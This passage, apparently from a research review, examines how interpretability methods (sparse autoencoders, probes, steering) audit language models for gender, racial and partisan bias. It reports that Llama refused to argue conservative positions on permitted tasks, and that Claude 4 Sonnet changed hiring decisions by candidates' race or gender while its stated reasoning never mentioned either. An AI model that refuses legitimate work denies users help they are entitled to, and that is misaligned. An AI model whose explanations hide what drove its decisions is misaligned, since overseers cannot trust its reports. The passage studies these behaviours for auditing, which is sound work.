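Removing a known concept can go wrong too. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove gender from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured skew, or how far the gender balance of its search results differed from that of the photo collection, with 0 meaning no difference. The usual method, which uses a probe to choose SAE features and sets them to zero, increased the skew from 0.114 to 0.260, though with a wide margin of error. Choosing the features differently reduced it to 0.061 but badly damaged the model's ability to classify hair color. Removing a single direction, built from the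 SAE's encoder weights, reduced the skew to 0.079 and left that ability almost intact.

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests start from a concept the researcher has already named, so the tests don't count against using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. In one of their examples, researchers studying what makes news headlines popular found more hypotheses that were statistically significant with SAE features than with topic models or by prompting a language model. In another, features showed that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented "rabbit" as the final word of the second line before it began that line, which the researchers then confirmed by intervening. Peng and colleagues allow that better methods may also make SAEs competitive on known concepts, and cite the work of Arad and colleagues as a sign of this.

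The clinical study fits their distinction well. Race was a known concept, and a sentence in the prompt corrected the models' judgments of real patients better than ablating race features did. But the researchers found the associations with cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration by reading the text that activated the race feature, without having to list them in advance. In an audit for bias, the group is usually known and the attribute often isn't, so both sides of this argument can be right, one about the group and the other about the attribute.

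## What have these methods found about partisanship?

The developers of the leading models already test their outputs for political lean, and they have a commercial reason to. According to Fortune (2025), AI companies face new procurement rules from the Trump administration, and complaints about bias can become a business risk. Researchers who study the internals of small open models have found that a probe can predict a writer's party from the activations quite accurately. It is harder to show that the probe detects party itself, because party correlates with topic, style and many other properties of the text.

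### Measuring lean from answers

On agree-or-disagree questionnaires such as the Political Compass, a score near the center is ambiguous, because a model that answered at random would also score near the center. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the smallest models often get central scores because they respond weakly to the content of the statements, not because they hold moderate views. Multiple-choice questions also cover only a small part of what people ask language models.

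OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead uses about 500 open questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

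OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. But most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't show how often bias appears in political conversations.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced the automated test that uses pairs of opposed requests. Mythos 5.1 later scored 98.3% on this test. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were used as graders, they agreed on 92% of the pairs they both judged, while people agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

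Graders can agree on most pairs and still apply different standards of fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap between the graders was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

### Reading ideology from a lawmaker's name

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) tested whether three chat models represent political position internally. The models were Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model for a statement by each of 552 named US lawmakers and recorded the activations just before the statement began. They looked at attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier words, and fitted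 a separate linear probe to each of Llama 2's 1,024 heads.

Kim and colleagues used probes to predict lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They trained the probes on half of the lawmakers and tested them on the other half. For the best head in each model, the predicted and actual rankings of the unseen lawmakers had a correlation between 0.846 and 0.861. With shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15, roughly the highest expected by chance among a thousand probes.

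Much of that correlation could come from party alone. Suppose the two parties are equally large and every Republican votes to the right of every Democrat. A probe that identified party perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If its ordering within each party had a correlation of r with the true ordering, the overall correlation would be 0.75 + 0.25r. A score of 0.85 therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.4, so the probes seem to have found some ideology beyond party, but their correlation within each party is much weaker than their overall correlation.

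The model could also have memorized facts about famous politicians. Kim and colleagues addressed this by applying the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 US news outlets. The predictions correlated with ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The model may have memorized the reputation of Fox News too, but a direction that works for both lawmakers and news outlets is more general than a list of voting records. The probes worked less well abroad, with a correlation of 0.531 in Llama 2 for 411 parties around the world. The correlation was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but weak or negative in some other countries.

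Steering along the probes' directions also changed what the models wrote. The researchers had the models write 1,134 short essays on issues such as abortion and gun control while steering between 16 and 96 attention heads at once. Steering more heads worked better. With 64 or more, steering strength correlated with the essay's slant at 0.607 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. In Llama 2, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540. The last 11 layers also contained heads that predicted ideology, but steering those had no effect (a correlation of −0.022).

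### A probe for party in 190,491 tweets

A model can infer a lot from a lawmaker's name, so a test that leaves the name out is harder. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. When shown one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time.

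Tam then ran every tweet through the model and trained a logistic regression at each layer to predict the party. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose layer 18 for further study because the signal was stable there and enough layers followed for an intervention to take effect. The probe's AUC at that layer was 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation, which is the fairer measure because it tests the probe on held-out tweets.

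Tam interprets the rise in the probe's score across layers as the formation of an abstract political representation, but part of the rise may only reflect how much of each tweet the activation contains. Tam extracted the activation at the tweet's last position, and in the first layers it contains little besides the last word or word piece. As later layers bring in the rest of the tweet, the score would rise even if the probe relied only on particular words.

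The difference between the two parties' mean activations did much worse than the trained probe, with an AUC of 0.715 compared with 0.945. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but both methods use a single direction, so the gap shows only that the difference in means is a poor guide here. This is probably because it ignores how much tweets vary within each party. For example, if the difference in means overlapped with tweet length, only a trained probe could learn to correct for that.

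The gap between the probe and the model's own answers is more surprising. An AUC and an accuracy aren't directly comparable, but Tam also reports that the two parties' scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores form two bell curves, a cutoff midway between them would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. Tam concludes that the model encodes far more about party than its answers show. This may be right, but the probe was trained on about 150,000 labeled tweets and the model was given none, so some of the difference could be information about this Congress that the probe learned in training. A classifier trained on the tweets' word counts would show how much of the signal was available without Llama.

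### Author, date and topic

Congress has 535 voting members, so the dataset contains hundreds of tweets from a typical author. Tam does not report keeping each author's tweets entirely in either the training or the test data. If the same people appear in both, a probe can predict party by recognizing a senator's home state, favorite hashtag or way of signing off, which the training data pairs with that senator's party. Kim and colleagues avoided this by testing on lawmakers who were not in the training data.

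Tam found that the probe's direction was stable across rounds of cross-validation, with cosines of about 0.9 or more. This doesn't rule out the problem, because any two rounds of five-fold cross-validation share three-quarters of their training tweets, and with a random split they would share nearly all the authors too.

Date is another possible shortcut. Donald Trump was president for most of the period covered, and Joe Biden for the last two years. Democrats attacked Trump's administration and Republicans attacked Biden's, so a probe could use hostility to the president in office as a sign of party if the tweets were unevenly spread over time. Such a probe would make systematic mistakes if it were trained on tweets from before January 2021 and tested on later ones. The dataset includes each tweet's date and account name, so this test and a split by author would need no new data.

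Topic is harder to separate from party. If Democrats tweet more about voting rights and Republicans more about the border, a probe can predict party well from topic alone, without picking up anyone's position on either issue. Control tasks wouldn't detect this, and Tam doesn't report testing the probe on held-out topics or comparing tweets about the same bill.

### The axis in features

To see what the axis consists of, Tam trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the same tweets. An L1 penalty failed to make the features sparse, leaving more than 27,000 active on the average tweet, so Tam switched to top-k with 64 active features. At layer 18, a probe on these features had an AUC of 0.911, against 0.935 for the raw activations, so the SAE lost a little of the signal.

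Tam found recognizable political content in five of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party. One fires on attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration, censorship and energy, and its 30 strongest tweets were all Republican. Another fires on voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 were all Democratic. The other three were almost as one-sided. A sixth feature fires on heated rhetoric from both parties, and its top 30 tweets split 16 to 14.

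Tam picked the features for their weight in predicting party, so their one-sidedness is less impressive than it looks. Their themes are more informative. They suggest that the probe combines several party talking points, many of them tied to a topic or to who was president, rather than measuring a single left-right scale.

### Pushing the model along the axis

The best evidence that the probe's direction carries political content comes from steering the model along it. If the probe had learned only authors' habits or topics, steering should not reverse the model's position on a fixed topic. Tam tested this with 150 sentence openings, using pushes equal to 15 to 30% of the activation's size. When pushed left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with comprehensive coverage for every American. When pushed right, it invented a quotation from a Republican congressman calling the plan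 "a nightmare for taxpayers". It answered a question about what car to buy similarly either way.

But the effect was not reliable. For "Repealing Obamacare would", pushing the model in either direction produced arguments against repeal. Tam (2026) acknowledges in *The Neutral Mask*, a companion paper from the same month, that amplification sometimes produced left-leaning text when right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa. Neither paper gives the share of the 150 prompts for which the text shifted in the expected direction. A blind rating of the completions would have supplied that figure.

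Tam also doesn't report testing random directions for comparison. A model could easily continue an opening like "Medicare for All would" with either support or opposition, so steering with a random direction might also flip its stance. The car question shows that steering doesn't disrupt every answer, but it can't serve as this control because car advice has no opposing side to flip to.

The pushes were also probably much larger than the natural differences between Democratic and Republican tweets. On the probe's scale, the average Democratic tweet scores −0.086 and the average Republican one 0.080, a gap of 0.166. A push of 15% of the activation's length would equal that gap only if the length were about 1.1. Activations must usually be several times longer than that, because a single SAE feature in the companion study had an average strength of 1.2, with 63 others active alongside it.

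Removing the probe's direction from the model gave mixed results. The model then described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", and some other completions still leaned left. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread through the model's weights, that partisanship may have further dimensions, or that later layers may rebuild it. The theorem behind *LEACE* supports the idea of further dimensions. The AUCs of 0.715 and 0.945 show that the probe's direction is not the difference in means, so by that theorem some linear trace of party must have survived the ablation.

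Tam goes further and argues that the model infers a user's party and tailors its answers to it. The experiments don't test this, since none of the prompts came from a user who had revealed a party. One could test it by having users mention a party early in a conversation, checking whether the score along the axis moves, and then resetting the score to see whether the answers change. The current evidence shows that changing the score can change this model's answers, but not that the model ordinarily uses the axis to produce them.

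### Before and after alignment training

*The Neutral Mask* examines where the axis comes from by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version has only learned to predict text. The Instruct version, used for the tweets, also went through the second round of training, which Tam calls alignment training. Tam gave both versions 84 prompts, most of them sentence openings about politics, history or science, and projected the layer-18 activations onto the axis. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

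| On 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different SAE features active | 706 | 244 |

Given the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model wrote in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the Instruct model described the think tank from the outside and listed its positions. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the output.

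The argument depends on the difference between an SAE feature's alignment and its activity. Alignment is the dot product of the feature's direction with the partisan axis, d · ω, and is the same for every input. Activity, z, is how strongly the feature fires on a given input. The feature adds z(d · ω) to the partisan score, so even a strongly aligned feature adds nothing when it is inactive. In the Instruct model, all five political features were inactive on all 84 prompts. In the base model, they fired occasionally. For example, one fired on the Heritage Foundation, and another fired on questions about abortion and about healthy breakfasts.

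This distinction is useful for any audit, but it isn't evidence that the structure survived. Alignment depends only on the dictionary and the probe, and Tam used the same ones for both models, so the alignments would have been identical whatever the training had done. Tam also observed that steering moves the partisan score equally in both models. This too would have happened regardless of training, because adding a fixed vector to an activation always changes its dot product with the axis by the same amount.

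The tweets provide better evidence. The probe was trained on the Instruct model and works there, so this model still encodes something that separates the parties. The five features also fired on tweets in the Instruct model, so training did not switch them off in general. It is not known whether the base model encodes party along the same axis, and Tam notes that its scores can't be read as partisan without a probe trained on that model.

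The narrower range of scores may partly come from the prompt format. In the tweet study's steering experiments, the Instruct model continued the sentences it was given, but here it answered them as if they were questions, which suggests the prompts were formatted as chat messages. Chat messages all end with the same formatting marker, so if Tam read the activation there, the scores would be more alike and fewer features would fire, regardless of how training had affected partisanship. Giving both models the same plain text and reading the activation at the same word would show whether the format narrowed the range.

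Tam also steered both models with single features on 12 prompts. When pushed along the feature for anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model described them neutrally. At full strength, this push moved the partisan score by 1.46, nearly nine times the gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweet. (The same table gives a shift of 12 for a push of 6 along the axis itself, so its figures may be double the true values.) The Instruct model's neutral output is impressive given such a large push. But in *The Amplifying Mirror* the same model wrote partisan text when Tam pushed it along the whole axis, so the axis must still have some effect on its output.

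### A Republican score for neutral text

The Instruct model's mean score of 0.169 is further right than the average Republican tweet's, yet its answers were balanced. Tam split the score into 0.114 from a constant in the SAE's decoder, 0.041 from the active features and 0.013 from the reconstruction error. Tam attributes the constant to the average position of congressional tweets, but that average must lie between −0.086 and 0.080, so it can't account for the full 0.114.

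One feature accounts for nearly four-fifths of the features' share. It activates on numbered lists, citations and formal investigative language, on topics from Hamas to election reform. Of the 20 top tweets that Tam sorted by party, 18 were Republican. The Instruct model tends to answer in structured lists, so its answers score as Republican because of their format.

This is direct evidence that the probe's score reflects style as well as party. The probe alone would have made a neutral model look conservative, but adding the SAE showed which part of the score came from formatting.

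### Feature counts and refusals

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) uses features to explain why models sometimes refuse to argue a political position. The study compares the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 126 political statements. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative, with and without arguments for either side. Gemma readily took on both roles, but Llama often refused the conservative one, especially on contentious social issues. When Kabir steered the models toward conservative answers, Gemma gave more of them, while Llama mostly refused more often.

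The statements activated 18,458 different SAE features in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. Gemma had 7.3 times as many features per statement as Llama. Kabir concludes that Llama refuses because it lacks the internal features to reason from a conservative perspective, not because of a safety rule.

The counts are weak evidence for this. They include every feature that fired on a political statement, even those unrelated to politics, and they depend on how many features each SAE allows to be active. That number was about 158 for Gemma and 50 for Llama in the collections that Tumurchuluun and colleagues used for the same two model families, a threefold difference unrelated to ideology. When Kabir counted only features that fired more often on one kind of answer than on the other, the lead shrank to 368 against 157.

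An ablation gives the idea more support. When Kabir removed 71 political features from Gemma, the model's refusal rate, previously negligible, rose sharply on most topics. However, Kabir counts any missing answer as a refusal, and some of the added refusals came from the model failing to follow instructions. Removing 71 random features of similar strength would show how much of the rise came from general damage to the model.

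Tam's experiments also show that Llama can write conservative text. The base version of the same Llama model wrote, without steering, that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people, and the Instruct version produced conservative arguments when pushed. Playing a consistent conservative across 126 statements may take more ability, but training that discourages the role seems at least as likely to explain the refusals.

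### Why party is harder to audit than gender

In a hiring audit, an auditor can change Emily to Lakisha to signal a different race and leave the rest of the application intact. Changing the partisanship of a political text is harder. Turning a Democrat's tweet about abortion into a Republican's means rewriting the argument, which also changes the vocabulary, sources and tone. An auditor can still swap "College Democrats" for "College Republicans" on a résumé, but this only tests how a model treats partisans, not whether its own writing leans toward one party.

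*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic, which removes the largest differences in subject matter. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) has models process the 10,000 most common English words while playing a liberal or a conservative, then compares the two sets of vectors. The inputs are very closely matched because both personas process the same words, but the comparison shows how a model represents liberals and conservatives, not the model's own leaning.

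A single left-right axis may also be too simple. Hu and colleagues note that France's National Front, usually described as far right, supported left-leaning economic policies. They use four scales, for economics, foreign relations, civil liberties and social values. In Llama 3 8B, statements favoring free markets, which they class as right-leaning, overlapped with statements favoring civil liberty, which they class as left-leaning. A probe trained on party labels would have to put these two kinds of statement on opposite sides. Gender is also complicated, but auditors rarely have to choose among several scales to measure it.

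The hardest problem is choosing the neutral point. In hiring, the neutral point is naturally equal treatment of equally qualified applicants. In politics, it could be the midpoint between the parties in Congress, the average voter, or the balance of expert opinion, and each of these varies by issue, country and year. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. In OpenAI's test, even the reference answers written to demonstrate objectivity don't score zero for bias.

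A probe doesn't solve this, because its zero point depends on its training labels. In Kim and colleagues' study, raters placed all three models' unsteered statements on the liberal side. But when the models wrote essays on the same nine issues, from differently worded prompts, the probes' average score for each model was slightly conservative.

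## Does a hidden association matter if outputs are fair?

Fair treatment is easier to define in lending than in politics, because two applicants with the same finances should get the same answer. A model that gives them the same answer in a test may still link race to creditworthiness, and that link could affect decisions the test didn't cover.

### Mortgage applications that differ only in the name

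*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) makes the most direct case that fair outputs can hide a problem. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application and a distinctively White name on the other. Their main model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with 48 layers. They allowed it to answer only A for approve or B for deny.

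Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It made different decisions for the two applicants in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favoring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10 (p = 0.83). With so few disagreements, the test would probably have detected a gap as small as one percentage point. Approvals rose with the credit score, so the model wasn't answering at random.

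The researchers then compared the two groups' average activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The distance between the averages grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal and then suppresses it at the end as a kind of fail-safe.

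The lengths alone are weak evidence for this. The racial difference was about 1% of the size of the activations around layer 24, where it began to grow, and still about 1% near the end, where it peaked, so it grew roughly in step with the activations. The final drop may also be a change of scale, since models of this kind rescale their activations before predicting the next word. If the last layer were removing the racial difference, the two activations in a pair should become more alike there, but their cosine similarity fell slightly.

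Steering provides stronger evidence. In 100 random pairs, Gemma had approved 32 White applicants and 31 Black ones. The researchers then multiplied the average racial difference in activations by up to 40 and added it to Gemma's activations. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest shift toward the Black average turned nearly all of the 32 White approvals into denials. Shifting denied Black applicants toward the White average turned far fewer denials into approvals.

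Steering in the late layers had little effect, even though the difference was longest there. But when the researchers added the layer-46 difference at layer 24, multiplied by only 10, it reversed every approval. They argue that the late layers therefore still carry a signal relevant to the decision. However, the layer-46 difference is much longer than the layer-24 difference, so multiplying it by 10 may give a larger push than multiplying the layer-24 difference by 40.

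The placebo tests have a similar problem. Tripathy and Buckmann built the placebo vectors from pairs of names of the same race, and steering with them reversed far fewer decisions. But these vectors were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same factors changed the model's activations less. Tripathy and Buckmann report no test with placebo vectors or random directions of the same length as the racial difference vector.

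The asymmetry is hard to interpret too. Gemma denied almost three-quarters of the applications, including many from people with very poor credit. An intervention strong enough to get a borderline applicant denied may be too weak to get someone with very poor credit approved, whatever the model associates with race. A fairer comparison would use approved and denied applicants who start equally close to the cutoff.

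The results also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B made equally fair decisions, but steering worked best on Black applicants and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, although they were the only valid answers to the prompt.

Tripathy and Buckmann also got Gemma to discriminate by changing its instructions or retraining a tiny part of it, so its fairness in the standard test does not guarantee fairness under other conditions.

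Finally, they searched for race features at four layers, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a collection for the Gemma 3 models. They ranked the roughly 16,000 features in each SAE by how much their activity varied with race after accounting for the applicant's finances. The top-ranked features had nothing to do with race. The researchers suggest that the model spreads race over many features, or that the SAEs are too small to include it. A race feature might also fire only on the name, in which case they would have missed it if they read the activations at the last position, as they did elsewhere in the study.

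### An expertise score that shifts with the user

The mortgage study measured how a model represents race, but not what it associates with race. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tried to measure an association between groups and competence. They averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The difference is an expertise direction, and an activation's component along it is the user's expertise score.

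The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on 2,000 work questions from 20 professions. They followed each question with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." Their output measure was the answer's reading level, calculated from sentence length and word difficulty.

The score gave sensible results in basic checks. It was higher for adults than for children, and nearly always higher for users who worked in the relevant profession than for others. Steering toward expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away lowered it.

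According to the main text, the score also shifted with race and gender, while the reading level hardly did. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, the reverse of the usual stereotypes. Stating the user's profession reduced the differences in two of the models but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B. High-income users also got more complex answers in most professions.

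But the caption for the chart of these results reports no significant differences by gender or race. The chart shows both expertise scores and reading levels, and the caption doesn't limit the statement to either. If it applies to both, the experiment provides no evidence of a hidden racial or gender difference.

The study's hiring experiment contains a similar contradiction. The main text says that internal signals differed between groups but hiring rates did not, while the appendix reports no significant differences in either. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average expertise scores for Black and White men and women were all between 34.91 and 35.07. So the study gives reasonable evidence that the expertise score shifts with income, but its evidence on race and gender is unclear.

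### Strong associations and equal scores

The Chilean surname study by Abdullah X is the best evidence that a model can have a strong association without it affecting the model's decisions. The study collected 8,256 responses from eight models, including commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual and a model might be reacting to rarity instead of status. All eight models gave elite surnames a higher probability of high status than rare ones, and seven gave them a significantly higher probability than common ones.

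For the decisions, the models scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each applicant had four pieces of relevant evidence and appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one. A nonsignificant difference can result from too little data, so Abdullah X used an equivalence test. A model passed only if the data ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction.

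| Model | Association: extra probability of high status for elite surnames (points) | Decision: extra score for elite surnames (standard deviations) | Passed equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
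| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

The two GPT models failed because their results were too imprecise, not because they favored elite surnames. Llama 4 Maverick did favor them slightly (p = 0.040), but with eight models there is about a one in three chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

The individual results are more informative than the correlation of 0.201 between association and decision. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relation could be strong. Abdullah X calculated the correlation from raw score differences, but it would be about −0.19 with the standardized differences in the table. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, it was 0.065. Nearly all the decision effects are close to zero, which leaves little variation for the association to predict.

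The main prompt made the models guess a surname's status, so it could have produced associations that they wouldn't otherwise express. That doesn't seem to explain Gemini's associations, because when another prompt let it decline, Gemini still inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the common or rare ones.

The decisions may also have left little room for an association to matter. Each applicant's evidence implied a correct score, and Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the correct ones. Real résumés are more ambiguous. When the prompts left out the explicit weights for the evidence, elite surnames still had no significant advantage after correction for multiple tests. But the planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts were not done because the study had reached its budget limit.

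### What does steering prove?

Subject to the reservations above about missing controls, the mortgage study's steering results show that the racial difference can strongly affect Gemma's decisions, but not that Gemma uses it without steering. Replacing a White name with a Black one moves the activation along this direction by one unit on average, because the researchers defined the unit as the average difference between the two groups. Their matched pairs therefore already test a change of this size, which altered 22 of 1,500 decisions without clearly favoring either group. By comparison, a steering push of 40 units is about 40% as large as the activation itself.

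The study doesn't report how far real applications range along this direction, so there is no evidence that any of them comes close to 40. A push that large may not represent even an application with several racial cues, such as a name, a college and a neighborhood, though these might well add up to a few units.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested how the effect of steering depends on its strength. They gave a Llama model ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. In a second version, they shuffled the translations among the words so that the examples no longer showed the task. The difference in activations between the two versions is the natural change that good examples produce. They also built a steering vector that made the model translate again despite the shuffled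 examples. They ran the same kind of test on a Qwen model, using verbs and their past tenses.

The steering vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the typical natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. They had 82% of the effect of restoring the natural activations at that layer and every later one in Llama, and 54% in Qwen. Shortening the vectors to the natural length reduced these figures to 1.7% and 0.7%. Other vectors of the same length did little in Llama, but in Qwen a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the task's own vector. These results cover only two tasks, both chosen because steering worked well on them, but they show that steering can succeed without imitating anything the model does on its own.

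Copying the exact natural activation into the shuffled run at only one layer had almost no effect either. The models clearly use correct examples, so the information must also reach the answer by other routes. So if a natural-size push at a single layer changes no mortgage decisions, that doesn't prove the model ignores race.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how an unnatural activation can mislead a researcher. Grant and colleagues built small examples in which such an activation switches on a part of the network that ordinary inputs never reach. The output then confirms the researcher's hypothesis, but for the wrong reason. Even replacing one component of an activation with a value taken from another natural activation can produce an unnatural one. If all natural activations lie within a circle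 of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural activations are often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the difference.

In one study, steering Llama-3-8B along an expertise direction changed its hiring decisions, but the model showed no sign of using that direction without steering. When Fuentes and Mueller steered it toward expertise, the share of job candidates it would hire rose from 95.3% to 98.9%. When they steered it the other way, the share fell to 41.2%. Without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, 0.17 compared with 0.16. If Llama normally relied on this direction to judge candidates, the accepted ones should score higher. Llama rejected only 21 of the 444 candidates, so the small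 reversal may be chance. In the two Gemma models, accepted candidates did score higher, though only by about 0.2 and 0.4 on scores of about 35 and 67.

The push may not have been specific to expertise either. Fuentes and Mueller found that directions for most job-related traits were very similar to one another, and steering toward collaboration made Llama hire everyone. They also built a direction from résumés that did or didn't fit the job, and steering against it cut Llama's hiring rate to 2.7%. But they chose its layer and position based on how strongly it pushed the answer toward "yes", so the large effect isn't surprising.

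Other recent work has better controls. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, measures its pushes in units of the natural spread within each class and ranks each effect against those of 100 control directions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares its interventions in Gemma 3 with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. It also disturbs the activations by a similar amount at the next word position, where the effect on the model's stated confidence is very different, so general disruption can't explain the result. These checks would have made the mortgage study much more convincing.

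Shih and colleagues also give an example of good evidence of use. They trained a model to apply a series of moves to a state and write down the new state after each move. They then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the changed value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits. This test works because the rule for updating the state is known. Hiring decisions have no such rule, so the closest equivalent is to start with a real gap between groups and see whether removing race from the activations closes it.

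### Closing a real gap in hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, did this for hiring. The researchers gave 111 résumés for IT jobs to three commercial models and four open ones, varying only the name and pronouns on each résumé. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompts had little other context, the models selected candidates from different demographic groups for interviews at nearly equal rates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name (Meta), the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its website.

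Gaps reached 12 percentage points and always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the racial gaps were between 6 and 9 points. They remained about as large when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. The models' explanations did not reveal the cause. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

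The researchers could edit only the open models. At every layer, they took a direction u for race and another for gender from a set of invented scenarios, and found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along each direction. During the hiring test, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If Black candidates averaged 3 along the race direction and White candidates averaged 1, moving every candidate to the midpoint would put them all at 2. Ordinary ablation would put them all at 0, far from both groups, and in early tests this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving to the midpoint shifts each group's average by only half the difference between the groups, although individual activations can move farther.

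The table shows the racial gaps, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favors Black candidates.

| Model | Gap with little context | Gap with Meta's details | Gap after the edit | Overall interview rate before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 53.5% → 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
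| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% |

Mistral is the clearest case. After the edit, its interview rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates was almost unchanged at 33%. The edit seems to have done little except remove an advantage for Black candidates.

The result for Gemma-3 12B is harder to interpret. Its interview rates were 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates before the edit, and 67% for both afterwards. The rate for Black candidates, the favored group, rose by 8 points, so the edit must have changed more than the racial gap. The model's MMLU score also fell by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 for the other models. The study doesn't report editing random directions for comparison. Random edits seem unlikely to have closed the gaps in all four models, but they would show how much any edit of this kind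 changes the interview rate.

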